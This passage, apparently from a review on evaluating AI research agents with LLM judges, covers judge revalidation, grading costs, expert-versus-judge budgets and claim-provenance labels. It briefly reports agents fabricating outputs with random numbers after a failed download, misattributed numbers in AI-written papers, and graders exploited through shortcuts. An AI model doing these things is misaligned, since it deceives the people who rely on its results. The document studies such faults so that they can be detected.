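Zhang and Yang test a new version of a judge on a fixed set of 48 proposals, some sound, some flawed and some ordinary, before it grades anything important. Each test takes about 200 calls to the judge. If more than half the scores are the same, the evaluator shouldn't use the new version. If the ranking of the proposals changes more than it would between runs of the same version, the evaluator should keep the old version or rescore the earlier work with the new one. If only the average score changes, recalibration may be enough.

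Such a small set can give an inaccurate estimate of a change's size. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the small set and 0.11 SD on the larger pool, while GPT-5.5's was 0.45 SD and 0.73 SD. Newer models may also recognise public cases. The new Qwen version recognised 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%, so evaluators should keep their test cases private.

A fixed set contains only old work, so it can't reveal a change in the agents. The judge could grade every old case exactly as before and still miss most of a new agent's faults. To detect this, experts have to grade a fresh sample from each new agent, which doubles their work when the evaluator compares two. In the example of the two equal agents, suppose experts grade 100 submissions from each and the judge grades another 1,000. PPI++ would estimate the difference between the agents to within about ten points. A seven-point lead would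 therefore be unproven, but the estimate couldn't show that the agents are equally good.

Judges from other model families are cheaper than expert review and can give a useful warning that a judge has become unreliable. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could detect the false credits because the trained model had never been rewarded for satisfying the panel. This advantage disappears once a developer uses the panel's scores for training or selection. Agreement between families is also weak evidence that a grade is right. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, underrated Gemma 3, a model from its own family, placing it 11.5 points behind Qwen.

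Random audits of current work can detect all of these problems, as long as the evaluator samples the agents' final submissions, after any selection by the judge. The audits' main limits are the number of reviews needed to find rare faults and the experts' own mistakes. When an audit finds a problem, the evaluator can rewrite the judge's prompt. *PromptOps* warns that a rewrite can fix known failures while making correct grades wrong, so the evaluator should rerun the fixed set after every rewrite and then test the new prompt on fresh cases.

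## What grading costs and which checks to delegate

Expert time is the largest cost in most evaluations, and evaluating each new agent adds to it. PaperBench gives the most complete cost breakdown, though its prices date from early 2025.

| Cost | Basis | Per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | OpenAI's o1 working for 12 hours | $400 |
| Writing the rubric | 40 hours at $100, shared among 32 runs | $125 |
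| Judging | o3-mini, 50 million tokens in and 2 million out | $66 |
| Expert grading | 12 hours at $100 | $1,200 |

Starace and colleagues assumed the 12 hours and the hourly rate, and they say that grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. The 40 hours for a rubric is a cautious reading of their "many tens of hours". Their 646 runs covered only 20 papers, so the cost of each rubric was shared across many runs. An evaluator who wrote such a rubric for a single original experiment would pay the whole $4,000, over three times the price of expert grading. Reruns cost very little because the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. A script that trained large networks could cost more to rerun than to judge.

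Agent runs in 2026 vary widely in price. The two agents of Kirgis and colleagues each spent less than half of their $3,000 allowance for model use. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for subscriptions, but their first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered rates. That usage produced 45 potential papers and eight proposed laboratory programmes, or roughly $300 each at those rates. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite ScientistTwo, a Google research system that averaged about $3,800 per problem.

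An evaluator can estimate the judge's cost by applying a model's prices to PaperBench's token counts, which are 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per submission. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, grading a submission would cost 50 × $5 + 2 × $25, or $300. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen five- to tenfold a year on the benchmarks researchers have tracked, while the price of the most capable model has risen. An evaluator who always wants the best judge therefore shouldn't expect the cost to fall.

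Expert review now often costs more than the work being reviewed. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that reviewing each of their 53 items takes three working days, which they think is probably an underestimate. At $100 an hour, that comes to $2,400 per item and about $127,000 in total, roughly eight times the metered cost of producing the work.

The cost of revalidation depends on whether the judge or the agent has changed. Suppose an evaluator keeps 50 cases that experts have graded at $2,000 each. Having a new judge regrade them costs $3,300. If the agent is new, the evaluator needs 50 new expert grades, which cost another $100,000.

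### Dividing a budget between experts and the judge

Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to estimate the pass rate of a large batch of finished experiments. A judge grade costs $66, and an expert grade costs $2,000 (20 hours at $100 an hour). As in the earlier example, experts would pass 30% of the batch, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

Spending everything on experts buys 50 grades and a standard error of √(0.21/50), or 6.5 points. The alternative is to have the judge grade N submissions and the experts grade m of the same submissions. With the best weight for the judge's grades, the formulas of Chen and colleagues reduce to

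variance = 0.21 × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N]

where ρ² is again the share of the variance in the experts' grades that the judge's grades account for, here 0.37. More judge grades shrink only the second term. At the best split, an extra dollar lowers the variance equally whether it goes to the experts or the judge, which gives

N/m = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × expert price/judge price] = √(0.37/0.63 × 2,000/66) = 4.2

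The judge should therefore grade about 181 submissions and the experts 44 of them. The standard error falls to 5.9 points. Reaching that with experts alone would take 61 grades and cost $122,000, so using the judge saves about $22,000.

Plain prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge's grades full weight, produces a less precise estimate than using no judge. At its best split, 40 submissions get both expert and judge grades, 263 get only the judge's, and the standard error is 7.3 points. Full weight adds too much of this judge's random error to the estimate, and paying for the judge leaves money for ten fewer expert grades.

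The next table shows how the answer changes with the judge, using the best weight throughout.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Price per judge grade | Submissions judged | Expert grades | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 0 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 85% and 80% | $66 | 181 | 44 | 5.9 points |
| 85% and 80% | $10 | 600 | 47 | 5.4 points |
| 90% and 90% | $66 | 272 | 41 | 5.0 points |
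| 95% and 95% | $66 | 393 | 37 | 4.1 points |

The judge's accuracy matters more than its price here. Making the original judge free would only reduce the standard error from 5.9 to 5.1 points. A judge that was right 95% of the time could cost about $490 per grade and still match the original 5.9.

A weak or expensive judge isn't worth using at all. If r is the judge's price divided by the expert's, the judge helps only when

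ρ² > 4r/(1 + r)²

If the judge costs $66 and an expert costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.12, and the judge in the example is well above it. But the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study of journal reviews needed only about 4.3 hours per assessment, which would cost $430 at $100 an hour. The threshold would then be 0.46, which the judge does not reach, so the evaluator should spend the whole budget on experts.

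Costly agent runs also reduce the judge's value, because each additional judged submission needs another run. If each run cost $400, paid from the same $100,000, experts alone could grade just under 42 submissions, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The best mix would be 60 judged submissions, 36 of them also graded by experts, with a standard error of 7.0 points. Above about $500 per run, the judge no longer helps. If runs are as expensive as those of Kirgis and colleagues, an evaluator who wants a pass rate should have an expert grade every submission. The first calculation applies to a laboratory that already has a backlog, because it has already paid for its runs.

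All of this assumes that the evaluator knows ρ² in advance. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from a pilot sample, and 20 or 30 cases give only a rough estimate. But the standard error changes slowly near the best split, so a moderate mistake in ρ² increases it only slightly.

### When one result deserves an expert

An evaluator who has to decide whether to trust a particular experiment needs a different calculation. Expert review is worth buying when

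chance of a fault × cost of missing it > price of the review

In the earlier example where 5% of submissions were faulty, a flagged submission had a 12% chance of a fault and an unflagged one 1.6%. A $2,000 review therefore breaks even at a loss of about $17,000 ($2,000/0.12) if the submission was flagged and $125,000 ($2,000/0.016) if it wasn't. If the plant laboratory would lose only a few days of computing by wrongly adopting label smoothing, it should skip the review in either case. If it was about to spend $50,000 on cameras designed around the new classifier, it should pay for a review only if the judge flagged the experiment.

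The rule assumes that the expert will find any fault. If the expert finds only 80% of faults, the break-even losses rise to about $21,000 for flagged work and $156,000 for unflagged work. A higher fault rate lowers them by much more. If half of all submissions were faulty, the newer auditor's estimated error rates would imply an 83% chance of a fault in flagged work and a 20% chance in unflagged work. Review would then pay for itself at losses of about $2,400 and $10,000, respectively.

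At the same prices, screening 1,000 submissions at the 5% fault rate costs $66,000 for the judge and $648,000 for expert review of the 324 it flags. This finds 39 of the 50 faults, at about $18,300 each. Expert review of every submission would find all 50, at $40,000 each.

The evaluator may also be unable to get more expert time at a reasonable price. It can then rank the cases by the chance of a fault times the harm of missing it, and have experts work down the list until their time runs out. A few reviews should still go to experiments picked at random, regardless of rank, because experts would otherwise almost never review an unflagged, low-stakes experiment.

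### What code and judges can take over

Execution is the easiest check to delegate, and evaluators can add rules for tricks as they find them. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents in the Earth sciences, describes agents that, after a download failed, generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like model output. A code check now stops any run that does this. Another rule fails an agent that retrieves data three or more times without calculating any statistics. But under the protocol in *ReproBridge* (2026), a successful exit code isn't proof, and human verifiers must connect each reported value to the computation that produced it.

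Tracing numbers is harder when the agent hasn't annotated its sources. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from the AI-written papers in *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

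To check a numerical claim, one checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each matching number in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the wording overlaps enough and the real number scores higher than all ten decoys. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates (92%).

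However, the checker certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A sensible order is to let the checker certify what it can, have a model propose sources for the rest, and ask a person to confirm the numbers the conclusion depends on.

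An LLM judge should help check whether the code implements the described method, but it shouldn't be the only check. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ReAgent, a system that reads an agent's code and also runs it. The paper's manual audit of 96 repositories found 28 where the code and the report didn't match. ReAgent classified 78% of the repositories correctly, compared with 71% if every repository had simply been passed. The published scores imply that it caught 23 of the 28 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent repositories.

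ReAgent did better at deciding whether the reported results could be reproduced, with 91% accuracy. But of the 33 repositories whose results were reproduced, eight used a method that differed from the report, so a rerun can't replace reading the code. An auditor that finds one fault well can be nearly useless for another. When Shen, Wu and colleagues adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor to their task, it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, judging by the published scores.

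Delegating checks also requires complete files. Shen, Wu and colleagues started with 188 repositories and had to drop 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that code is available for 83% of systems, but random seeds and execution traces are available for only 38%. Evaluators who run their own agents can avoid missing files by refusing submissions without a full run record.

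Models can help check novelty by searching the literature. If a model finds an earlier paper with the same result, an expert can open it and confirm the match in minutes. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the result is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark in which the models found fewer than a tenth of the papers that were hardest to locate. Importance is a separate problem. In a project they describe, people graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful.

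The table combines these results with the best earlier evidence on each check.

| Check | Best evidence | Who should decide | Expert sampling that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Reruns exposed 70 of 74 faulty results (Dong); 91% accuracy on whether results reproduce (Shen, Wu and colleagues) | Code | A few passes, and failures by the strongest agents |
| Number tracing | Code caught 49 of 49 inconsistent reports but none of 25 consistent fabrications (Dong); 78 of 85 certificates were right (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Code for certified numbers, a person with a model's help for the rest | Uncertified numbers behind the main conclusion, and a few certified ones |
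| Match to the described method | 23 of 28 mismatches caught, 16 of 68 false alarms (Shen, Wu and colleagues); F1 of 0.72 on code criteria (Starace and colleagues) | LLM judge with the code, with an expert to confirm serious flags | Serious flags and a random sample of passes |
| Leakage and selective reporting | With the run record, 83% and 67% caught, 22% and 27% false alarms, in 2025 (Luo and colleagues) | LLM judge to screen, a script to test its criticism, an expert where no script can | Unresolved flags and a larger random sample of passes |
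| Soundness of design | On single designs, judges correlated with experts at 0.41 and 0.54, and experts with each other at 0.73 (Kuroki and colleagues) | Expert, who can use the judge's criticisms as a list of points to check | Every result that someone will act on, and a random sample of the rest |
| Novelty and importance | Experts rejected both agent papers; the agents' own AI reviews never accepted them either and raised many of the same issues (Kirgis and colleagues) | Expert, after a model has searched the literature | Every result put forward as a discovery, with a second expert on importance |

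The evidence is strongest for the first two rows and weakest for the last, which depends on two bad papers. Almost all of it comes from computing, but the division of checks looks similar in at least one laboratory field. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends validated scientific software for operational checks because it costs less than calling a model, and says that choices such as how to model noise may still need an expert.

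Language models may not be good at deciding which checks code should do. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes a trial on synthetic data that replaced a judge with code only where the two agreed on held-out cases. Code took over about a third of the checks, and fidelity to the judge fell by about five points. This was a single preliminary run, and the paper no longer bases any conclusion on it. For now, a person should decide which checks to give to code and test each one before handing it over.

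Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that a field delegate a type of judgment to agents once audits of the field's own results show that the agents judge no worse than people, and stop if a later audit shows otherwise. This is a good rule, but audits vary greatly in cost. Showing with 90% confidence that at most 1% of passed work is faulty takes 230 expert reviews, which would cost $460,000 at $2,000 each. An expert can check a single PaperBench criterion in under 15 minutes, or at most $25 of time, so 230 such checks would cost under $6,000. Evaluators can therefore afford to show that a judge is reliable on narrow questions long before they can afford to show it for whole experiments.

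The audits have to include cases where automated graders agree. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared two ways of producing a figure for reports on electricity use. The two methods gave the same figure in 43 reports, and that figure was wrong in 35 of them.

### Labels that say how a claim was checked

Gusev and Bernal Neira also propose that every published claim be labeled as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person. They argue mainly that without such labels, a researcher with more agent output than anyone can read must either publish it as if someone had checked it or withhold useful results. Labeling each claim would also be more informative than labeling the whole paper, since the same report can contain a number traced by code and a recommendation that nobody has examined.

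*From FAIR to AWARE* gives a small example of a problem that labels showing each number's source could prevent. An agent said that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's memory, and the text did not distinguish it from the numbers calculated from data.

The four proposed labels are too coarse to use alone. "Machine-checked" could mean that a script ran, that a number matched a log or that a computer verified a proof. Even a verified proof can establish the wrong statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which the proof checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. "Audited by sampling" describes a batch, so a claim could carry that label even if no person had read it. Readers would also need the audit's date and estimated error rate, and the versions of the agent and the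 judge.

Readers may also assume that the labels rank human review highest. According to the same paper, reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. For a number in a table, a certificate from a tested program may be better evidence than a reviewer's signature.

Honest labelling could also reduce authors' credibility. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a series of 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. If journals made labels optional, authors whose work had been checked least would have the most reason to omit them. Requiring labels would remove that option, but authors could still exaggerate how much checking was done.

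The system that runs the checks should therefore write the label. CrossAudit already issues something similar, a receipt, when a submission passes. The receipt identifies the exact version of the files and of the rules, and includes a digest, a short code computed from all the findings. Anyone with the records can recompute the digest to check whether anyone has altered them. The receipt proves which checks took place, but not that the checks were good.

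With these additions, the labels seem worth the little extra work they take, since a well-run evaluation already records most of what they need. *ReproBridge* asks human verifiers to state what they checked and any deviations they couldn't resolve, which is a better example to follow than a one-word status. In the leaf experiment, the label on the 92.4% average could note that code had traced it to the logs and that a rerun gave a similar figure. The label on the claim that label smoothing improves accuracy would note that an LLM judge had flagged the use of test photographs to choose the setting as a problem, and that no expert had yet reviewed this objection. The recommendation for plant-disease classifiers in general would be labeled "not checked".
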